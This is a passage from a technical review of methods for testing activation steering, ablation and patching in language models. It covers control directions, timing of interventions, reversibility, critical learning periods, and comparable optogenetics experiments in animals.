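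If the output responded equally to eight directions and not at all to the rest, a random vector would on average have 8/4096, or 1/512, of the sensitivity of a vector inside those eight. It would have to be about 23 times as long to change the output as much. A steering vector can therefore change the output more than random vectors of equal length merely because it lies in directions to which the output is sensitive.

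Matching KL divergence removes this advantage, but only for the neutral texts and number of tokens the experimenter chose. On the prompts that test the behaviour, the same vectors may still differ in how much they disturb the output.

Two interventions can also be compared by how much else they change when they have the same effect on the target. Wang and colleagues steered models towards a verb form such as "runs" until that form had a set share of the probability, between 30% and 90%, and then measured the KL divergence over all unrelated words. A version of their method that ignored F when choosing the direction typically had 1.3 times the divergence of the full method in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times in Llama and 2.5 times in Qwen. In the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models, the difference was no longer statistically clear. The comparison excludes every case in which either method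 missed the target, so it's a poor test against random directions, many of which would never reach it.

### SteerCheck

*How Far Can You Steer?* used several of these controls on 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, with 20 control directions of each kind. Steering shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while each kind of control had an average effect close to zero. The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of random directions in 105 of the 109 cases at equal length, and in 92 at equal KL divergence. It beat the same percentile of shuffled-label directions of equal length in only 79 cases.

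The near-zero average for shuffled labels is misleading. A shuffled direction is as likely to push away from the target as towards it, so strong effects in both directions cancel. The experimenter therefore has to look at the whole range of effects and at how closely each control resembles the steering vector.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, added it at layer 28, and measured the change in the logit difference between two possible answers on 128 prompts. They compared the vector with 960 control directions: 320 random ones, 320 from the subspace of the top eight principal components, and 320 with shuffled labels. They adjusted the strength of each until the KL divergence on neutral text was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at its effect on sycophancy. They also chose the tests and a significance threshold of 0.01 in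 advance.

The steering vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the steering vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

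The vector's average effect is therefore significantly larger than that of the random and subspace directions, but it narrowly fails the shuffled-label test. On that test, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 320) ≈ 0.016, which would have passed at the more common threshold of 0.05.

Shuffled directions resemble the steering vector because shuffling doesn't remove what the pairs have in common. Suppose each difference d(i) consists of a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 4 whose direction varies from pair to pair. The plain average keeps the shared part, which becomes the steering vector. Shuffling gives the differences random signs, so adding pairs shrinks both parts of the average at the same rate. The experimenter then scales the result back up to match the steering vector's strength, and its cosine with that vector is typically about 3/5 = 0.6 in size, positive or negative,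 regardless of the number of pairs.

Luo and colleagues calculated the same ratio for their data and got 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58 in the cosines. Across 21 combinations of dataset and layer from two related series of Qwen models, 15% to 48% of shuffled directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the steering vector.

### Interpreting the failed test

The four shuffled directions that outperformed the steering vector are similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so their results don't show that unrelated directions work as well. The steering vector's failure to outperform them also doesn't show that steering had no effect, since adding the exact opposite of the vector moved the logit difference by −3.90.

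It does undermine the claim that this vector is the only direction for the behaviour. Luo and colleagues sorted all 960 controls by their cosine with the steering vector and averaged the effects in each group:

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

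Directions about 73 degrees away from the vector still had nearly three quarters of its effect. The groups mix different kinds of control, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. It also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

A vector may pass the shuffled-label test without representing the trait it is named after. In the pairs Luo and colleagues used, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". The labels therefore separate those two words as well as two attitudes, so a vector that only made "No" more likely could pass.

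Another of their experiments suggests that this worry is justified. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, presenting each fact once with the user wrong and once with the user right. They scored each model's answers in two ways, for four comparisons in total. Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector that makes the model contradict the user.

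To pass the full test, which was fixed in advance, the vector also had to beat the controls on the prompts where steering helps least. The sycophancy vector failed this requirement against all three kinds of control. Nobody has measured how small an effect this comparison can detect, so the failure is weak evidence that the vector is no better than the controls on those prompts.

Luo and colleagues ran the full test on vectors that make a model continue English text in French, to check that a vector could pass it. These vectors passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector that makes text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

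These positive controls used a different kind of shuffling, with exactly eight plus signs and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs, which cancels whatever the pairs have in common. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, the shuffled directions would be almost perpendicular to the steering vector instead of having a typical cosine of 0.6 with it. This version of the test is therefore probably easier to pass than the one the sycophancy vector failed. None of the passes was robust when Luo and colleagues allowed for slight violations of the assumption that the labels within a pair are interchangeable.

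### Patching and steering at the same site

In their experiment with shuffled worked examples, Shih and colleagues also tried patching at the layer and token where they steered. They built the steering vector from the attention heads that did most to restore the task (three in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Llama-3.1-8B), averaging the heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts.

Every intervention acts on the last token of a shuffled prompt. Its score is how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, divided by the increase from a reference patch to the chosen layer and every later one. Because the reference patch also overwrites the final layer, it reproduces the model's prediction after correct examples, at least for the first token of the answer. It multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama.

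| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the correct prompt, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| The prompt's own difference from the correct prompt, enlarged | 61% | −10% |
| Average difference from the correct prompts, enlarged | 61% | 9% |
| Steering vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |
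| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

Patching the last token's activation at one layer achieved less than 2% of the reference gain, although the patched activation is exactly what the model computes there when the examples are correct. That activation therefore isn't enough to restore the task. A likely reason is that later layers can still read the shuffled examples at earlier token positions. The task could still be represented at other positions, or the model could work it out in later layers.

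The full-size steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. If the effect in Qwen were proportional to vector length, the 54% effect at full size would fall to 0.7% at natural size. The vector's small size is therefore enough to explain the tiny effect there, without assuming a threshold.

In Llama, even the difference between the prompt's own activation and the correct one pushed slightly the wrong way when scaled up to the steering vector's length. Shih and colleagues used only 64 prompts per model, too few to rank the four directions that worked in Qwen. The 95% intervals overlap, at 38% to 72% for the intended vector and 51% to 84% for the vector from another task.

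The experiment is too limited to show that steering is specific in Llama and unspecific in Qwen. It covers one task and one layer per model, and the tasks differ, so the contrast may come from the tasks. The researchers also chose settings in which steering worked well, and tried only one random direction in each model. They matched the directions by length, so some of the failed directions may have disturbed the output less, although the random direction in Llama clearly had an effect, lowering the score by 32% of the reference gain.

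Direction-specific effects may also depend on how the answers are labelled. Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering did not reverse with the labels, although it should have if the vector represented "the right answer". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random directions of equal length. The steering vectors had a large average advantage with the original answer labels (4.9 on a standardised scale) but none with the labels reversed, so they would have clearly passed a test that used only the original labels.

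### Random directions as a control for ablation

Ablation needs the same kind of control, because removing any direction from the residual stream removes some information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for a type of response it calls derailing. Ablating this direction reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers. The random ablation did affect the model's output, changing the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers.

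Matching random directions to the chosen one by length is an even less adequate control for ablation than for steering. Ablating a direction r of length 1 subtracts (rᵀh)r from the activation h, so the size of the change depends on how much of h lies along r. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions held 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance of the activations, while random directions held 0.05% to 0.26% on average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its own control, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at the same layers, has this weakness. A larger effect from the chosen subspace may mean only that the model uses that subspace heavily, regardless of what it represents.

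One remedy is to scale the random ablation until it removes as much as the real one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this for a vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B. Ablating the direction in the first eight layers had an effect of 15.2 percentage points. Twenty random directions, scaled to change the activation at every token as much as the real ablation did, had an average effect of −1.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none had as large an effect as the real direction.

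This scaling makes the two interventions equal in size but changes what the control does. If an activation has a component of 10 along the real direction and 0.5 along the random one, subtracting 10 from each leaves 0 and −9.5. The control then pushes the random component far past zero, as steering would, instead of removing it.

Choosing controls that are naturally as active as the target avoids this problem. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 internal features that seemed to help a steered model notice and correct its own mistakes, then compared the result with ablating three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the chosen features lowered the rate of self-correction by about one percentage point, from 3.8% to 2.8%. With the random sets, the rate rose slightly to 4.2%, but the rise was not statistically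 significant.

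## Timing: when an intervention acts and how long its effect lasts

A researcher can steer a model for one token or a whole conversation, and ablate an attention head before or after training. Timing can change the result even if the direction, layer and strength stay the same.

### Four clocks

In a neural network, the order of the steps matters, not the seconds they take. A faster computer finishes a forward pass sooner but computes the same activations. A language model has four such orders of steps.

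| Clock | One tick | What a change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One layer of a forward pass | Later layers of the same pass |
| Token position | One token of the text | The same position and later ones |
| Generation step | One newly written token | That token and everything after it |
| Training step | One update of the weights | All later versions of the network |

Token positions and generation steps do not correspond one to one in the prompt. The model processes a 20-token prompt in a single pass, so all 20 positions belong to one generation step. After that, each step adds one position.

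Four quantities describe the timing of an intervention on any of these clocks:

- The onset is the delay between the start of the intervention and the appearance of its effect.
- The window of application is the period during which the intervention is on.
- The sensitivity to the moment is how much the effect changes when the researcher moves a window of fixed length and strength.
- The carry-over is the effect that remains after the window closes.

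Suppose a researcher steers a model towards French during generation steps 3 to 5 and runs it on many prompts, recording the share that produce a French token at each step. Without steering, this share is 2% at every step.

| Generation step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French tokens with steering | 2% | 10% | 55% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The largest increase is 78 percentage points. If the effect counts as present once it reaches half of that, it appears at step 4, and the onset is one step. With a threshold of 5 points, it would appear at step 3, and the onset would be zero. The carry-over at step 20 is 58 points. Averaging over many prompts is necessary because the steered and unsteered texts diverge after the first changed word, so tokens at the same position no longer correspond.

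### Precise application and precise effects

Software can apply every method at an exact moment, and how long each one usually lasts is a convention. Patches usually cover a single forward pass, steering usually continues for every new token, and weight edits usually stay in place. But a weight edit can also last for just one pass if the researcher restores the old matrix afterwards.

An intervention's effect is harder to confine than the intervention itself. A change made after layer 12 at token 7 can affect any later token through the attention heads in layers 13 and above. If it leads the model to output a different token, that token becomes input to the next forward pass, so even the first layer's computation changes.

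Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use light to silence neurons, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) show how to measure it in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*. They shone a laser on the cortex of awake mice and recorded neurons at several distances from the beam. In most of their methods, the light excites inhibitory neurons, which then silence nearby excitatory neurons. The laser's controller can switch it within about a microsecond, but the silencing took much longer.

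| Event | Time after the light goes on |
|---|---|
| Inhibitory neurons start firing more | 1 ms |
| Silencing becomes detectable | 4 ms |
| Silencing is almost complete | 18 ms |
| Silencing is almost complete 2 mm away | About 10 ms later |

Silencing also spread further than the light, which reached only a quarter to half a millimetre. With most methods, when activity at the centre of the beam fell by 90%, neurons more than a millimetre away still showed half that reduction, in a brain about 10 mm long. This is probably because silenced neurons stop exciting their neighbours, which then become less active too.

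After the light was switched off, the neurons became more active than they had been before it came on, and took hundreds of milliseconds to settle. Their activity overshot by about 10% after half a second of light, and by more than 30% after four seconds, even at low power. Dimming the light gradually over 100 ms made the overshoot smaller.

Experimenters use such measurements to choose their time windows. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* describes a task in which mice hear a sound, wait, and then feel a touch on a whisker. The researchers silenced one cortical area at a time in one of these phases. For the sound phase, the window ran from 50 ms before the sound began to 300 ms after, and the light then dimmed over 100 ms. Because the overshoot can outlast the dimming, the cortex was probably disturbed for longer than the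 stated window.

A researcher can make the same kind of measurement in a language model by recording how far the activations differ from an unsteered run at every layer, position and step. Silencing spreads gradually through the cortex, whereas one attention head can carry a change to any later token within a single layer. After the hook is removed, any remaining effect comes from cached keys and values and the text already written, and the network does not rebound as the mouse neurons did.

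### One token too early or too late

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, found directions for verb tense in two language models and tested where to add them. In one example, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B with several sentences, each written twice, and then with "It is snowing." for it to repeat. They added the past-tense vector at different tokens.

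| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| Final tokens during generation | It was a day |

The model predicts the verb while it processes "It", so steering at that token can change "is" to "was". One token later, "is" has already been generated, and steering can only affect what follows. Steering over several generated tokens changed the tense but also ruined the sentence.

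Steering the prompt had an effect when applied to all of the verb's tokens, but not when applied only to the last one. Klerings and colleagues suggest that steering the last token alone can't overwrite the tense information in the earlier tokens. Steering the prompt failed altogether when the task was to change a sentence's tense rather than repeat the sentence. These comparisons cover only two tenses and three examples per task, so they show that position can matter this much, but not how often it does.

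A verb's tense depends on a single generation step, and other properties of a text can also emerge abruptly. *Blink of an eye* (2025) uses the term "critical windows" for the few steps in which a feature of the final output appears. Its examples come from language models and diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. An intervention that misses such a window may seem too weak when the actual problem is its timing.

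### Trading duration for strength

How strongly a researcher can steer a model depends on which tokens they steer. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the vector the same way each time and looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs started to become incoherent.

| Tokens steered | Limit in Gemma-2B | Limit in Llama 2 7B |
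|---|---|---|
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

In both models, steering could be at least ten times as strong at the last prompt token as at all prompt tokens before it damaged the text. A strength of 10 would leave the text intact when applied to the last token but wreck it when applied to the whole prompt. That result would be weak evidence about which window is better, because each needs its own strength.

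Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive how strength and duration trade off within one attention head. Suppose a later token gives attention w(i) to position i. Adding λr at every position in a set S changes the head's output by

λ W_V r × Σ w(i)

where W_V is the matrix that computes the values and the sum runs over S. Adding βr at the single position j changes the output by β W_V r × w(j). If steering leaves the attention proportions unchanged, the two changes are equal when

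β = λ Σ w(i) / w(j)

If a later token gives half of its attention to the prompt and 5% to the prompt's last token, steering only that last token takes ten times the strength of steering the whole prompt to have the same effect on an attention head's output. Zhu and Zhu tested this formula in OLMo 3 7B by comparing weak steering at 128 positions with stronger steering at one. Of the strengths they tried at the single position, the predicted one came closest to reproducing the head's output under weak steering.

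The formula may partly explain the limits that Gao and colleagues found, but not why the models tolerated the same strength at all output tokens (up to 32) as at a single prompt token. The limits are round numbers that the researchers chose by trial, so the ratios are approximate.

### Steering only the opening

In their main experiment, Zhu and Zhu steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They compared this method, which they call prefix steering, with steering at every token. They tested four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem.

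The short burst often kept most of the control that full steering gave, and did less harm to accuracy on general or mathematical questions. Five tokens generally gave more control than one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Full steering was still stronger in some cases. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt also worked well for sentiment, politeness and one of the two formats, while steering worked better for refusals and the other format.

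In one of their examples, a user asks for instructions to synthesise an opioid, and the researchers steer only the last token of the prompt. The model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse without further steering. The word "Sorry" alone could explain why the refusal continues, since a refusal naturally follows it.

This may also be why steering the last prompt token failed to change "It is snowing." The answer starts with "It" in either tense, so the first word doesn't settle the tense, and the repeated sentences in the prompt continue to favour the present. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model reasons at length before its final answer and the opening burst still affected how it wrote that answer.

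Zhu and Zhu do not determine whether the effect persists in the model's internal state (here, the cached keys and values) or in the text it has written. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by feeding the steered text to the unsteered model, which would compute a new cache from the text alone.

### When a model uses information

The best moment to steer may also be the best moment to record a steering vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors for emotions, topics, refusals and nonsense from activations recorded at different moments, then added them during generation in the same way. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 25% for vectors from the last token after a complete answer, even though the text by then contained the wanted behaviour.

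Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations that prepare a behaviour, rather than those that record it. But averaging over every token of the prompt and answer still gave 43%, and in a Qwen model it did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt.

Activation patching can show more directly when a model uses a piece of information. Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, one layer and position at a time. The share of the preference for "Rome" that returns might look like this:

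| Layer | Patch at the landmark's last token | Patch at the final token, "in" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0% |
| 15 | 60% | 30% |
| 25 | 0% | 100% |

At layer 5, patching the landmark's position is enough to restore the answer because the model computes everything else from that position. By layer 25, the final position has already received the information, so the patch is too late to restore the answer. The information therefore moves from the landmark to the final token somewhere between these layers.

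The table doesn't show where the model retrieves the Colosseum's location. The model might retrieve "Rome" at the landmark's position in layer 8 and then copy it to the final token, or it might copy "Colosseum" to the final token and retrieve the city there in layer 20. The numbers would be the same in either case, so the full score at layer 25 may reflect computation done much earlier.

Patching the output of a single MLP instead of the whole residual stream can narrow this down, because it copies only what that layer adds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies patches after each part of each layer in small networks that process nested brackets, to find where information about the innermost open bracket becomes sufficient. It also blocks attention from one token to another to test whether the network needs that connection.

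### Clamping activations during training

Intervening on a finished network can show what the network does now, but not what was necessary for it to learn to do that. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) therefore intervened throughout training in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They used a method modelled on optogenetics, which they call clamping, to hold chosen activations at fixed or computed values while the rest of the network learned.

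An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed. After "A 0 B 1 A", it predicts "0". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position. In the small two-layer networks that Singh and colleagues trained, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly rose to almost 100%.

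A sudden rise can come from several parts that are useless without one another. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, the network has to learn three numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and its error is ½(1 − abc)². Training changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. Each number grows slowly until the others have grown, and then all of them grow quickly. If the experimenter clamps b and c to 1, a grows at a rate of 1 − a, which starts at 0.9 and falls smoothly as a approaches 1. The sudden change disappears because the growth of a no longer depends on b and c growing first.

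Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to the network by giving it some of the necessary steps ready-made:

| What they clamped | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sudden change, over about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar sudden change |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Sharper change, over about 75,000 steps |
| The first layer and the matching of tokens | Smooth improvement |
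| The first layer and the copying of labels | Mostly smooth improvement |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: copying in the first layer, matching tokens, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly overlooked the last part.

Ablating heads also had different effects during and after training. In the finished network, removing any one of the eight heads in the second layer reduced accuracy by at most about 1%, so most of them looked unnecessary. But when the network trained with only one of those heads from the start, it learned the task more slowly, though eventually almost perfectly. Ablation after training can't reveal that the extra heads sped up learning.

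A later experiment moved weights from one point in training to another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on images whose labels stayed the same throughout training. At first the network learned to copy the label paired with a matching image in the context. Later it relied on memorised image-label pairings, as long as the right label appeared somewhere in the context.

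To find the source of this change, they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training. This made little difference to versions from after the initial phase of learning. When they froze the first layer at an earlier point, the network's strategy stopped changing. The change in strategy therefore came from the first layer, even though the heads that produce the answer are in the second. Both studies used very small networks, so they are more useful as examples of method than as evidence about how large language models learn.

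### Critical periods

The harm done by a problem during training can also depend on when it occurs. Kittens that can't see through one eye early in life may never gain normal vision in it, while the same deprivation does much less harm to an adult cat. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern in networks that classify small photographs. They blurred all the images for the first part of training, then trained on sharp images for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal.

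Blurring the images changes the training data instead of the activations or weights, but the experiment is a good model for measuring how an intervention's effect depends on its timing. Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs and varied only the start. The damage was greatest at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and blurring late in training did little or no harm. A 40-epoch window is too wide to locate the peak precisely.

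The critical period appeared even when the size of the learning steps stayed constant, though it then lasted longer. It is therefore not due only to the usual practice of shrinking the steps during training, which makes late corrections less effective. The lasting damage also depended on the kind of deficit. Networks recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Training on random noise, which contains no information about images, did less lasting damage than training on blurred images, from which a network learns that images have no fine detail.

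*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same early sensitivity in simpler networks, which only multiply their inputs by a series of matrices. The effect depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data, so it doesn't require the biology of a developing brain.

The closest test in language models is a study of safety training, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text before that. Starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning worked best with a method that discards continuations the model marks as potentially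 harmful.

These results don't isolate the effect of starting earlier, because a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data in total. Achille and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the window's length fixed and varying only when it starts.

Early training can also leave a trace that ordinary tests miss. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. Traces of the first language remained, mainly in the lowest layers, and the models relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. When the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model never trained on the first language, the advantage disappeared.

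## Undoing temporary interventions, and how networks compensate

A researcher can remove a steering hook between one token and the next, but the text may stay changed. Whether the intervention then counts as undone depends on what has to return to normal.

Philosophers of causation call a causal relation reversible if returning the cause to its earlier value also returns the effect. The relation between a light switch and its lamp is reversible, because the lamp stays lit only while the switch is on. Breaking a bottle with a rock is irreversible, because the bottle stays broken whatever anyone does with the rock afterwards. An irreversible effect may still disappear for other reasons. For example, a bone broken by a falling bookshelf can heal whether or not anyone puts the bookshelf back.

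Hysteresis is a weaker kind of dependence on the past, in which a system's state depends on the history of the cause as well as its present value. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C, and the room is at 19 °C with the heating off. Cooling the room to 17 °C turns the heating on, and it stays on when the room returns to 19 °C. Warming the room to 21 °C then turns the heating off, and it stays off when the room returns to 19 °C. A further change in temperature can therefore reverse the effect of an earlier one, which isn't possible with the rock.

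A steering vector stops directly changing a model's activations when it is turned off, but the text it has already influenced remains in the context. A researcher who overlooks this can miss an effect completely. Suppose a researcher turns steering towards French on and off every ten tokens within one answer. The model switches to French in the first steered stretch, then stays in French because the text so far is French. All later stretches are French whether steering is on or off, so comparing them makes steering appear to do nothing. Comparing whole answers with and without steering would reveal the effect.

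### State reversal and behavioural recovery

State reversal returns a network's activations or weights to what they were. Behavioural recovery requires only that the original behaviour comes back, and it can happen without state reversal or even while the intervention is still on. Here are four things that could happen after steering has made a model answer in French:

| What happens next | Steering | Internal state | Language of the answer |
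|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher removes the hook and reruns the prompt | Off | As before | English |
| The researcher removes the hook, and the user asks for English | Off | Still affected by the French text | English |
| The researcher leaves the hook in place, but other parts of the network counteract it | On | Altered | English |
| The researcher removes the hook, and the model carries on | Off | Still affected by the French text | French |

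A test that looks only at the language of the answer can't distinguish the first three outcomes.

### What to restore in the middle of a text

Patching, ablation and steering are all fully reversible on a fresh run, because with fixed weights the prompt alone determines the activations. If the model has already begun to write, the researcher has four things to restore:

- **Activations.** The model computes new ones in every pass, so removing the hook stops any direct change from the next pass on.
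- **Cached keys and values.** The altered ones stay in use until the researcher loads a saved copy or recomputes them from the text.
- **Text already written.** The researcher has to delete every token written since the start of the intervention.
- **The random number generator.** Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even an untouched model can write something different the second time.

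Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.7 and "Paris" 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Rome" if it is below 0.7 and "Paris" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the draw is 0.65 in the original run and 0.75 in the repeat, the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris" without any intervention. To repeat the whole text with the same draws, the researcher can reset the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. To resume from the middle, the researcher needs the random number generator's state at that point. Neither is necessary if the model always picks the most probable token.

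Restoring only part of the list gives different experiments:

| Restored | What the model continues from |
|---|---|
| Hook removed | Altered text and altered cache |
| Hook removed, cache recomputed | Altered text alone |
| Hook removed, cache recomputed, text deleted | The original text, with new random draws |
| All of these and the generator's state | The original text, with the original draws |

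Only the last of these reproduces the original continuation. Even then, rounding differences can occasionally change a token, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. For most purposes, it is enough to delete the altered text and compare many new continuations with many from unaltered runs.

### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

Within a single forward pass, a researcher can test whether a steering effect still depends on the vector that started it. Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the vector enters at layer l, the residual stream at a later layer k is

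h′(k) = h(k) + cv + Δ(k)

where Δ(k) is everything that the layers in between wrote differently because of the vector. Subtracting cv leaves h(k) + Δ(k). Immediately after the addition, Δ is 0 and the subtraction restores the original state exactly. Further on, the effect should survive the subtraction if the layers in between have already converted the push into a representation of the task, because Δ then contains that representation.

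The experiment tested eight steering vectors in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four single-word tasks, such as translation. Seven vectors per model had a clear effect. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect remained only if the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 or later in Qwen, which has 28 layers, and layers 18 to 25 or later in Llama, which has 32. The effect therefore seems to depend on the vector staying present through most of the network.

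Equally strong comparison directions began to affect the answer at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. An effect that survives a late subtraction may therefore be partly what any large push would cause. Shih and colleagues say the two kinds of effect appear at similar depths, although the ranges they report are at least seven layers apart. Either way, they found no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state.

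The subtraction may also remove too much. Suppose the layers in between have erased 70% of the vector and written a separate signal for the task. Δ then contains −0.7cv as well as the new signal, and subtracting the full vector leaves −0.7cv in the residual stream. This could cancel the new signal and lead the experimenter to wrongly conclude that no such signal existed. The experimenter could avoid this by measuring how much of the vector is still present at layer k and subtracting only that much.

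The result is compatible with prefix steering, in which steering one to five tokens can shape a whole answer. The subtraction happens before the model has chosen a word, whereas in prefix steering the vector stays in place until the word is chosen, and removing the hook afterwards doesn't remove the word. The layers between the addition and the subtraction also store keys and values that later tokens can attend to, and the subtraction doesn't change them.

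Shih and colleagues' edits to the hidden bit show how the text can preserve a small change. When the model wrote the sequence of states itself in the second version of the task, it followed the edited branch on about 86% of items at each of the next three states. The edit acted on a single written state, but the model computed and wrote each later state from the one before it, which carried the change forward. In the first version of the task, the effect persisted less reliably, though still above chance.

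### Sudden loss and slow recovery in animals

In the brain, a reversible intervention can disrupt a behaviour more than an irreversible one. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced Nif, a small brain area, in songbirds and the motor cortex in rats. The birds' courtship songs and the rats' learned movements deteriorated severely, yet both skills recover on their own after permanent lesions of the same areas.

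The rat result began with an accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, which the rats could no longer do after an injection of muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts neurons off. During one injection, a researcher damaged a rat's motor cortex, and the team decided to destroy that part of the cortex completely. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly. Practice can't explain the recovery, because the rat had not performed the task since the injury.

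In the songbirds, Otchy and colleagues traced the discrepancy to HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and helps control song. Suddenly silencing Nif also disturbed HVC. After a lesion, HVC and the song both recovered within days, probably because HVC neurons adjusted their activity to the missing input. The immediate loss of song therefore showed that a sudden change in input disrupts HVC, not that Nif is indispensable for singing.

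A behaviour can also return while the circuit behind it remains abnormal. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals. After the songs recovered, single neurons in HVC still fired less than normal while the birds were in the dark, and one frequency band of the area's electrical activity was still stronger than normal.

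Compensation is much faster if another part of the brain holds the same information. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced one side of the premotor cortex in mice that were preparing a movement, and found that the activity encoding the plan was robust. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that showed why. When only one side was silenced, its activity returned to the planned pattern soon after the silencing ended, but when both sides were silenced, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each hemisphere can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets either one restore the other.

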